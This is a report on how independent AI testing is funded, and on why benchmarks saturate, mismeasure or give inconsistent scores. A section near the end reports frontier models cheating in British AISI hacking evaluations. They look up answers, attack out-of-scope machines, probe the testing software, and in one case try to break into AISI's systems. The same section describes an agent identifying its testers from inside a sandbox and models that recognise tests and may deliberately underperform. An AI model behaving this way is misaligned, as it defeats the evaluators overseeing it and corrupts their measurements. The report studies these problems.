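Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that outside evaluation needs a viable business model. Vals AI, founded in 2024, is trying to build one. It tests models on professional work, mainly in law, finance and software, and has also moved into cybersecurity, biosecurity, mental health and the laws of war.

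In August 2026 Vals raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, HRT Ventures and Next Ladder Ventures also invested, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Vals said its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. Its staff grew from eight to roughly 30 during 2026.

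Model developers pay Vals to test their models. Inc. Russia reports that Vals co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying to sit the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Developers learn where their models are weak and can improve them, while other businesses use the results to decide which model to buy. Vals keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on the answers. It also publishes sample sets to show what the tests involve, according to 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*.

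Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*, describes AI progress as "hill-climbing", in which developers repeatedly choose a measurable goal, see where a model falls short and improve it. Krishnan argues that investors have spent trillions on building AI and comparatively little on measuring it. On this view, a new test is useful to a developer largely because it provides a new goal. This gives developers a good commercial reason to pay for tests of legal or financial work, but a weaker reason to pay for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, because they would rather see a low score on those.

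Other firms follow a similar plan. LMArena began as a research project at Berkeley and asks the public to vote on models' answers. OpenAI, Google and xAI all use it to evaluate their models, according to a16z's *Investing in LMArena*. Sacra's *Public Benchmarks Enable Private Evaluations* argues that the public leaderboard attracts customers and that the revenue comes from the private tests they pay for. Much of what is known about these firms comes from their investors, who gain if the firms look indispensable. For instance, a16z's *Investing in Vals* describes Vals as AI's "independent scorekeeper".

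Scale AI, a commercial firm with its own safety research lab, made an agreement in February 2025 with the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two would design tests together, and Scale would run them. Scale said the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could test a model once and then choose whether to share the results with the American institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure.

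### The market in training environments

AI companies also buy environments and tasks for reinforcement learning, which closely resemble tests, and they buy far more of these than they do tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. The model acts in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code, and each task has an instruction and a way to grade the outcome. Evaluators build the same things to measure a model without training it.

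Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at firms that build environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but a few complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A contract worth $1 million a quarter would bring in $4 million a year, compared with $2.9 million for the largest grant listed under Open Philanthropy's 2023 call.

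Estimates of spending on RL environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. These figures may be compatible, because the first describes a plan for rapid growth and the second covers contracts signed in 2025 for part of the market. Spending $1 billion in a year would be five times the yearly average Anthropic expects to invest in embedded evaluation.

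This market could plausibly draw people away from testing. An employee of one environment firm told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A researcher at an AI developer thought the people best at building environments were probably those who create benchmarks "that actually get used". Mechanize, a start-up that reportedly works with Anthropic, has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Eight engineers at that salary would cost about as much as METR spent on all its salaries in 2024. Barnes has written that rapidly rising pay at AI companies makes METR's recruitment more dependent on fundraising.

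Still, none of this shows how many test designers have left, and there is some evidence that the two kinds of work compete for people less than they seem to. One founder of an environment firm said that finding subject experts was not very hard, but that managing them and checking the quality of their work was harder. The competition is therefore probably strongest for experienced people who can supervise a large project and spot ways for a model to cheat.

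Testing might even benefit from the market for RL environments. Buyers want graders that models cannot fool, so firms have a strong reason to improve them. Jennifer Li of Andreessen Horowitz said in Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies* that AI companies were looking for outside suppliers of "environments and evaluations". Some vendors already sell both.

But testers cannot simply reuse training tasks, because a model cannot be fairly tested on a task it has trained on. Training and testing also call for different levels of difficulty. For training, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, because it learns nothing if every attempt fails. A test of dangerous abilities should include tasks that no current model can do, or models will soon score near the maximum. Some buyers also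 pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive rights, which keeps other developers from buying the same tasks.

### The main sums side by side

The amounts below cover different periods and sometimes overlap, so they cannot be added. For example, money from the Audacious Project may also appear in METR's contributions for 2024. The philanthropic figures are mostly grants and pledges to named organisations, whereas the largest industry figures are plans. The last row shows training, only for comparison.

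| Who pays | What for | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Benchmarks from its 2023 call | $25 million | Multi-year grants |
| Audacious Project donors | Testing by METR and RAND | About $38 million | Commitment |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND's part of that work | $10 million | Multi-year (three years) |
| METR's donors | All of METR's work | $13.6 million | Yearly (2024) |
| METR's donors | METR's future work | About $71 million | Commitment (made in the six months to August 2026) |
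| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI, including research unrelated to testing | $47.8 million | Multi-year (since 2022) |
| Four AI companies and several philanthropists | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Multi-year (since 2023) |
| AI companies | METR's use of their models | No published value | In kind |
| Anthropic | Capacity for independent evaluation | At least $1 billion | Multi-year (expected over five years) |
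| Accenture | Capacity for independent evaluation | At least $1 billion | Multi-year (expected over five years) |
| Investors | Vals AI | $40 million | One-off investment |
| Anthropic | Training environments | Over $1 billion | Yearly (discussed in 2025, not confirmed) |

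## The main views on what holds rigorous testing back

Donors, companies and investors have promised far more money for testing than the field had a few years ago, but the people who fund and carry out evaluations disagree about what to spend it on. Some want better tests. Others think the main obstacle is AI companies' control over access, a shortage of qualified staff, uncertainty about what a test result means in practice, or evaluators' dependence on their funders. Many see several of these problems and disagree mainly about which matters most.

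### Better tests

In early 2024, lawmakers and AI executives were beginning to agree on a plan to test whether AI models were dangerous. Beth Barnes of METR and many other safety researchers warned that the plan might depend on tests nobody had invented yet, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

A year later, in its 2025 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving similarly worried that evaluation was too immature for the decisions governments and companies wanted to base on it. It cited inadequate benchmarks for dangerous abilities, an underdeveloped science of evaluation, and too little access to models for outside evaluators. People who want better tests emphasize the benchmarks and the science most, since grants can pay for both directly.

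Part of their complaint is that benchmarks become too easy for models. Scores on FrontierMath had risen from under 2 percent to 25 percent by the time of the call. The call also distinguished ruling a risk out from ruling it in. A model that fails an easy hacking test is probably not a dangerous hacker, but a pass shows little because a real attack may take far more skill. To rule a risk in, a benchmark has to include the hardest steps on a plausible route to harm, and the model has to identify and combine those steps on its own. A high score would then be strong evidence that the model could do serious damage.

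The scientific concern is that evaluators can see what a model does today but struggle to predict what the next one will do. Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to find out how abilities grow with a model's size and computing power, and which improvements to the tools around a released model should prompt new tests. It also wanted them to establish the minimum ability that would make serious harm possible. Without that threshold, a developer could not tell whether even a perfectly accurate score called for action.

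Good tests can also be too expensive for a small organisation. EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, which is well within the range of grants offered in the 2025 call.

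On this view, money should go to harder tasks, research on measurement, and shared software and standards. The work is unfinished. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. But grants would look like a poor remedy if models outgrew new tests about as fast as funders could replace them, or if excellent tests existed but evaluators could not run them on the models that matter.

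### Access to models and information

In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee responded to the idea that the company should submit to a strong outside audit. The employee knew of no third party that could perform one, and so did not consider it a real option. Anthropic had promised to ask outside experts to comment on its reports about capabilities and safeguards, and to fund new evaluators. The employee did not think the lack of an audit showed a lack of ambition.

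A critic objected that METR had wanted to try auditing but had worked under confidentiality agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation. Anthropic could give METR better access before a release and let it publish its findings. The critic added that an audit could examine a company's security as well as its models.

A METR author then conceded part of the employee's point. METR had limited capacity and could not promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice, which understandably annoyed them. METR also did not want to discourage competitors from starting up. But the author thought companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise.

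The METR author's argument rests on kinds of oversight that take much less labour than a full evaluation. An evaluator can comment on a company's draft safety policy, go through a checklist of good testing practice, or place one employee inside the company to observe. A shortage of evaluators is therefore a weak explanation for companies not doing more of these. The author also suggested that, if staffing really were the problem, a company could set up a formal relationship with METR. If METR was then too busy to run some evaluations, both sides could say so publicly and nobody should blame the company.

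Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, made a broader version of the argument to Axios in 2026. Chan said that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. To Chan, short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seemed "downstream of this problem". Testers often have to share a single connection to a model with other testers, which limits how much they can use it. More money would not let an evaluator in that position run a larger test before release.

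Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, favors testing models during training, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm inside the company before its public release. Such testing would require much deeper access than a preview shortly before launch.

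If these people are right, philanthropy can help mainly indirectly, by paying for the political and legal work behind a right to test, or for technology that lets a company open its models to outsiders with less risk of theft. Coefficient Giving wanted to fund such technology partly because it doubted that companies would keep giving evaluators early access as their own security rules became stricter. The case for putting access first would weaken if companies offered plenty of it and evaluators had to decline for lack of staff, or if evaluators with an employee's level of access learned little that they could not have found out from outside.

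### Qualified people

According to Business Standard, Barnes told Business Insider in 2026 that METR's difficulty was now talent rather than funding. It had raised a lot of money but was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The $71 million in commitments it has since announced would pay all 35 employees that top salary for about four years, leaving aside all other costs.

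Testing frontier models takes an unusual mix of skills. Testers have to understand a danger well enough to design a realistic task, notice when a model is cheating, and judge whether a poor result comes from the model or from a fault in the test. Finding people with these skills who are also independent of the AI companies is harder still. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with those companies during their careers.

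With people in short supply, funders should spend on training, on paying experienced evaluators to supervise newcomers, and on software that lets each person do more. Further grants for benchmarks might even do some harm if every new project competes for the same few designers.

A shortage of people is hard to separate from a shortage of money, though, because METR has to compete with rising pay at AI companies. In its June 2026 progress report, METR credited donors' generosity and strong interest from candidates for its recent hiring of researchers from top PhD programmes and experienced operations staff. If evaluators could generally fill their vacancies by paying more, the problem would be partly financial. The vacancies would be better evidence for Barnes's view if they stayed open at close to industry salaries.

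### What a result means outside the test

Some researchers doubt that a test score is good evidence of how a model will behave outside the test. Anka Reuel, a PhD candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. The problem grows as testers move from a model alone to a system built around it, and then to several interacting systems, because each step adds more things that could change the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research agreed that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test.

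*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) describes two problems with AI benchmarks. One is that the tests are too easy. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Harder tasks could make the estimate more precise, but they would not solve what Lee considers a deeper problem. Most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas at work, one task often depends on another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done a job well.

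Witkin argues that METR's time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. Part of the argument draws on METR researchers' own list of differences between the test tasks and real work. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake. An AI agent could do well on such tasks and still fail in an ordinary office.

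Mallen thinks test findings can be very meaningful, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence about safety. Neither Mallen nor Reuel told NPR that testers should stop building benchmarks. Witkin comes closest to the stronger claim that more tests of the familiar kind would add little.

People who accept that claim would spend the money on watching models do real work. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two examples. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, and that compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Anthropic and the firm Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in an office. People often have to step in during such trials, and researchers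 may read the agents' logs instead of counting successes. The paper acknowledges that each trial has a sample size of one and is hard to reproduce, but presents such trials as useful for early warning and for finding blind spots in benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call had partly supported this approach, since it was open to small tests with human graders.

Comparing benchmark scores with what models later do in practice could settle the matter. If the scores reliably predicted success in workplaces or in real cyberattacks, the doubts would be much weaker. METR's *November 2025 progress report* lists understanding this relationship among the aims of its capabilities research.

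### A payer with no stake in the result

Many evaluators are small, so a contract with one AI company can matter a great deal to them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, regard this dependence as a basic flaw in the current system. They compare it with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. The same pressure can affect honest evaluators too. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically pushed findings towards what management wanted.

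Payment for the evaluation is only one source of pressure. Evaluators who used to work for an AI company may own shares in it that they cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work there later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "true independence financially and otherwise". He worries that an auditor's business may "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom fears that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue will start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour.

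Donations avoid the direct conflict of interest, and METR considers its independent funding crucial to choosing its own research and thinks it helps keep that research accurate. But Koivula and Tlaie think philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of evaluators. They want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Anthropic also thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

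Evaluators with a new source of funding would still depend on companies' goodwill to work with unreleased models. METR has disclosed an incentive to keep that goodwill, NPR reports. Koivula and Tlaie accept that funding alone is not enough, and also call for sufficient access, a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

Financial independence would matter less than its advocates suppose if evaluators paid by companies published unfavorable findings as often, and in as much detail, as evaluators paid by donors. The two groups are difficult to compare fairly because a company may hire outsiders for routine tests and give the most sensitive questions to someone else or leave them untested.

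### How one shortage leads to another

These views are mostly compatible. Coefficient Giving listed poor access among its reasons for the 2025 call, the METR author admitted METR was short of capacity, and Koivula and Tlaie want access as well as money. People's emphasis can also change with circumstances. METR's team could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, but by mid-2026 METR had used the most capable internal models at four leading companies, so it makes sense that its leaders now worry more about hiring.

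Solving one problem can also make another worse. Embedded evaluation gives outsiders much better access, but it takes skilled people away from other work for weeks or months. Hiring former employees of AI companies eases the staff shortage but creates conflicts of interest. Company money can pay for a larger staff while making evaluators somewhat less independent. More realistic tests tend to take longer, so they are harder to finish when a company gives only a few days' notice.

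Some of these views do conflict, however. If Lee and Witkin are right, harder versions of today's benchmarks will measure more precisely something of limited interest, and Open Philanthropy relied too heavily on benchmarks in its call. Chan's and Barnes's views would also lead a donor to different funding decisions. If a law gave evaluators the right to test every frontier model for a month before release, several of their other difficulties would ease, on Chan's account. But if Barnes is right about hiring, many of those tests would not happen because nobody would be free to run them.

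### The questions that divide them

The choice between these views depends largely on five questions:

- **Do tests paid for by grants stay useful, and do they measure the right thing?** Coefficient Giving expected careful design to produce tests that last and that correspond to real dangers. Witkin doubts that even a leading benchmark says much about the world outside it.
- **Can money buy access to the models?** Grants can make access safer and cheaper for a company to provide. Kokotajlo thinks evaluators will remain weak until the law requires companies to let them in.
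- **Are people or computing the scarcer resource?** Barnes's answer is people. Axios reports that larger tests also use so much computing that good cybersecurity benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build.
- **Does the payer change what evaluators find or publish?** Koivula and Tlaie infer from financial auditing that it does. Chan's account suggests that evaluators may be cautious whoever pays them, as long as they need a company's permission to work.
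- **Would pooled, compulsory or public money work better?** A common fund would separate the evaluator from the company it tests, but someone would still have to choose the evaluators and set their standards. Koivula and Tlaie would give that job to an independent nonprofit, while Freedman wants the government to license evaluators.

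## Do funded tests stay useful and measure the right thing?

Tests can become outdated quickly. In 2024, the British and American institutes used Cybench and LAB-Bench, grant-funded benchmarks for hacking and biology. Two years later, neither seems to challenge the best models much.

### Cybench and LAB-Bench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In these "capture the flag" contests, teams look for a weakness in a program or website and exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. One task gives the agent the files behind a login page that asks for one-time passwords. The agent has to find a username and password in the files, find a mistake in how the page checks the codes, and use both to get in. It types commands, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer, which software marks right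 or wrong. The researchers also split tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the mistake, so that a model could earn partial credit.

The researchers got a human baseline from the competitions at almost no cost by looking up how long the first team had taken to solve each task. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are the fastest competitors' times, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary professional would take. Without hints, none of the eight models the researchers tested could solve a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. That left a lot of room for improvement, and the researchers intended Cybench to "remain relevant for years to come".

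Models have improved quickly at hacking since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own suite of short hacking tasks to measure models' time horizons, much as METR does for software work. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 saturated the suite soon afterwards. Cybench's tasks are similar and have been public since 2024, so leading models probably find them easy too. It is unclear whether either institute still runs Cybench. AISI's main hacking results published in 2026 come from its own tasks and simulated networks.

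LAB-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about research work in biology, such as designing a laboratory protocol or interpreting tables and figures. It aged even faster, and by early 2025 Coefficient Giving was citing it as an example of a benchmark at or near saturation, because the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of five categories. A successor, *LABBench2* (2026), requires models to write their own answers and often to find or open the documents they need. Depending on the model, accuracy is 26 to 46 percent lower than on the original, so some of the earlier high scores may have come from the original's easier format. *LABBench2* keeps the broad families of tasks from LAB-Bench, so the older benchmark was still useful to the people who built the new one.

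### Britain's simulated company networks

AISI's cyber ranges are much closer to a real attack than competition puzzles are. Experts build a simulated network of computers and services, and the model has to break in and move through it. The British government pays for the ranges, so they can be compared with tests that depend on foundation grants.

The range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

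AISI had meanwhile been preparing a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The designers left no intentional way in. A model had to take over the administrator's account in the research part of a fictional company's network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it.

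A model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A faulty router setting made the task easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models appear to be inside the network from the start (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. The result is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they could get into a well-defended company from outside.

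Success on Zero Energy also rose with little warning, from zero to 100 percent within a few model releases. On The Last Ones, AISI could watch the average number of completed steps rise from one model to the next. Zero Energy has no planned route, so partial progress is harder to count. In 2023, Open Philanthropy wanted tests with scores that rise gradually but was unsure how to get them. Making a test more realistic may make such scores harder to get.

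Some tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. In FrontierCyber, a suite from the security firm Irregular, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the Easy challenges rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any Elite challenges. However, the suite's difficulty labels are not a very good guide to how hard the challenges are for models, since GPT-6 Astra solved 30 percent of the Medium challenges and 39 percent of the Hard ones.

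### What a useful month costs

Suppose a foundation pays $1 million for a benchmark, an amount well within the range of Open Philanthropy's grants. Funding and building it take nine months, and models saturate it a year after its release. The benchmark costs about $83,000 per useful month. Because models keep improving during the nine months before release, it is useful for only 12 of the 21 months between the application and saturation.

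The cost therefore depends heavily on the pace of progress. Say that the hardest tasks take people ten times as long as anything models can do when the project begins, and that the length of task models can do doubles every d months. Models catch up after d · log₂(10) months, and nine of those have passed by the time the test is ready:

useful months = d · log₂(10) − 9

If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every eight months, as AISI first estimated for hacking, the test lasts 17.6 months and costs $57,000 per useful month. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the test lasts 6.6 months and costs $151,000 per useful month. To last a full year at that faster pace, the hardest tasks would have to be about 22 times as long as what models could do at the start.

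The next table returns to the simple example and varies it. The price of upkeep and the time that shared software saves are guesses.

| Case | Spending | Useful months | Cost per useful month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1 million | 12 | $83,000 |
| Shared software makes the test ready three months sooner | $1 million | 15 | $67,000 |
| Upkeep worth $200,000 adds harder tasks that last six months | $1.2 million | 18 | $67,000 |
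| Evaluators use the saturated test on weaker models for another four to seven months | $1 million | 16 to 19 | $53,000 to $63,000 |

The $83,000 a month is cheap if the results keep a government or company from misjudging a dangerous model, but it is wasted if nobody would act on the score.

### What is left after saturation

A common defence of saturated benchmarks, reflected in the last row of the table, is that they can still rule out risks in weaker models. A model that cannot finish The Last Ones with a generous budget is unlikely to be able to attack a harder network by itself. AISI uses the range in this way. After the best closed models had finished it, AISI tested models with downloadable weights on it to see how far behind they were.

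The defence is sound, but it does not hold for long. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Once the best models have outgrown a test, it will therefore probably stop ruling out much in open models within about half a year. AISI has also found that giving an agent more computing power changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, so failing a test with little computing power is very weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

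The defence also doesn't help with the most capable models, which are the main concern of developers' safety policies. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that its early test results were too strong to rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Failing to rule out this level doesn't show that the model has reached it, so a developer in this position has to decide on its safeguards without knowing whether it has.

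Saturated benchmarks can also leave behind useful software. The most widely shared example is Inspect, AISI's free framework for running evaluations. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, describes Inspect's three parts. The task holds the data, such as the questions and correct answers. The solver attempts the task, and is usually a model with instructions and tools. The scorer grades the result, either by comparing it with the correct answer or by using another model to grade it.

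An evaluator can change one part and keep the other two. BenchMarker, for instance, replaces the usual scorer with automated judges that check for leaked questions, badly written questions and shortcuts to the answer. The same software can therefore run a test and check its quality.

AISI is a government organisation, so British taxpayers pay for most of this work. It released Inspect in April 2024 and a collection of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals, that November. It has since added tools for isolating agents safely and for reading records of what they did. In June 2026, it published more of the software behind its own research. Outsiders contribute tests to Inspect Evals. Foundations help mainly by encouraging their grantees to use Inspect, as in the 2025 call.

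Shared software should outlast individual benchmarks because every test needs a way to connect to a model, contain it and record its actions, but the software needs upkeep. When AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings, the agent identified AISI and one of the human operators, and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline. AISI has since had to strengthen its security. Maintaining the collection of tests also takes a lot of work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that judging a test's quality often requires a subject expert, and that poor documentation makes published results hard to reproduce. Another weakness is that Inspect depends on one government. The code is free, so others could take it over if Britain cut AISI's budget, but they would have to pay for its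 upkeep.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark that stays difficult is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) published the largest recent review of this problem, *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for ones about language model benchmarks and used a model to screen the results. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 papers to study in detail.

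Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers were fairly generous and counted authors' arguments that their design reflected what users wanted. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and about a third included a human baseline. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many researchers took questions from whatever source was convenient, which can distort a test in unexpected ways. For example, mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them does not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

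These percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and covers conference papers, most of which were unrelated to the funders' calls. Cybench does better than most of the field on several of these points. Its tasks come from real competitions, it includes human solve times for comparison, and its designers wrote a solution for every task to prove it was solvable. But competition tasks usually test one skill at a time, and a real attacker may have to combine several, so Cybench is better evidence of hacking skill than of the ability to carry out a whole attack.

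Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure bias should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should be less similar to those of a reasoning benchmark.

Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly on how models ranked. Benchmarks of one ability, such as reasoning, often agreed about as well with benchmarks of other abilities as with one another. This could mean that the benchmarks are poor, or that better models tend to be better at everything. Either way, separate scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be less informative than they seem.

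The clearest failure is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias whose accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model, so a company could appear to have made a model fairer when it had only made it better at reasoning. The study left out tests with several rounds of interaction, so it has little direct bearing on agent benchmarks such as Cybench. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of the agent tests that foundations prefer.

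### Cheating and recognising tests

Even a well-designed task measures the wrong thing if a model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that is outside the task's scope. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. In AISI's hacking tests, models looked up solutions online, attacked computers that were not part of the exercise, and probed the testing software for the answer.

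Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI used another model to detect the attempts and may have missed some.

In one case, AISI accidentally set up an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against a less secure system.

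An attempt to cheat does not necessarily spoil a result. AISI's staff read the records of its published tests and, as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated the scores. But cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the records takes time, and there is no easy substitute. When AISI asked models about their cheating, fewer than half of the answers described it as wrong, and the models' written reasoning often did not mention it. A grant that ends when a benchmark is finished does not pay for this checking, which evaluators have to repeat for every new model.

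A different problem is that models typically recognise when they are being tested, as METR finds, and may then behave unusually well or deliberately perform badly. Making the tasks harder would not solve this. The agent OpenClaw identified AISI from its test environment, which shows how much such an environment can reveal, although it does not show that the agent would have changed its behaviour as a result. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

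### When the same test gives different scores

Scores can also differ simply because of the software used to run a test. Different teams have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Every Eval Ever* that the teams had used different evaluation software. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought they came from two models of quite different ability.

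Batzner and colleagues belong to the EvalEval Coalition, which received Founders Pledge's small grant for a dashboard of test results. They address the problem with a standard format for recording results. Each record can include who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, their settings, how they calculated the score, and the model's individual answers. Converters turn records from Inspect and two other common frameworks into this format, and anyone can submit results to a public database. By May 2026 the database covered more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks.

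The format makes some errors much easier to find. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared each answer with an official record. On one benchmark, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored zero. When they ran the model themselves, it produced answers, and some were correct. The average score alone would not have shown that the recorded answers were empty.

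But the format cannot recover details that nobody recorded, and in 98 percent of the results, the service or computer system that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. The database also depends on volunteers and works best for text-based tests of a single model.

The coalition's Evaluation Cards make these gaps visible to readers. A card combines the recorded results with descriptions of the benchmark and the model. It flags missing settings, shows how complete the documentation is, names who reported the score, and warns when different sources disagree. Researchers can see the technical details, while officials get a summary in plain language. (Researchers in Copenhagen had earlier proposed a separate format with a very similar name, described by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*.)

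In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) applied the system to about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these details, and the outsiders' records contained 17 percent on average. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other party's score to compare it with.

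When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half of cases. This is based on only 181 comparisons, and some of the differences may be due to chance. The original testers may also have kept details that are missing from a public database. But outsiders can use only what testers publish, which is usually too little to check a score or explain why two scores differ.

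### Do funders prefer new benchmarks?

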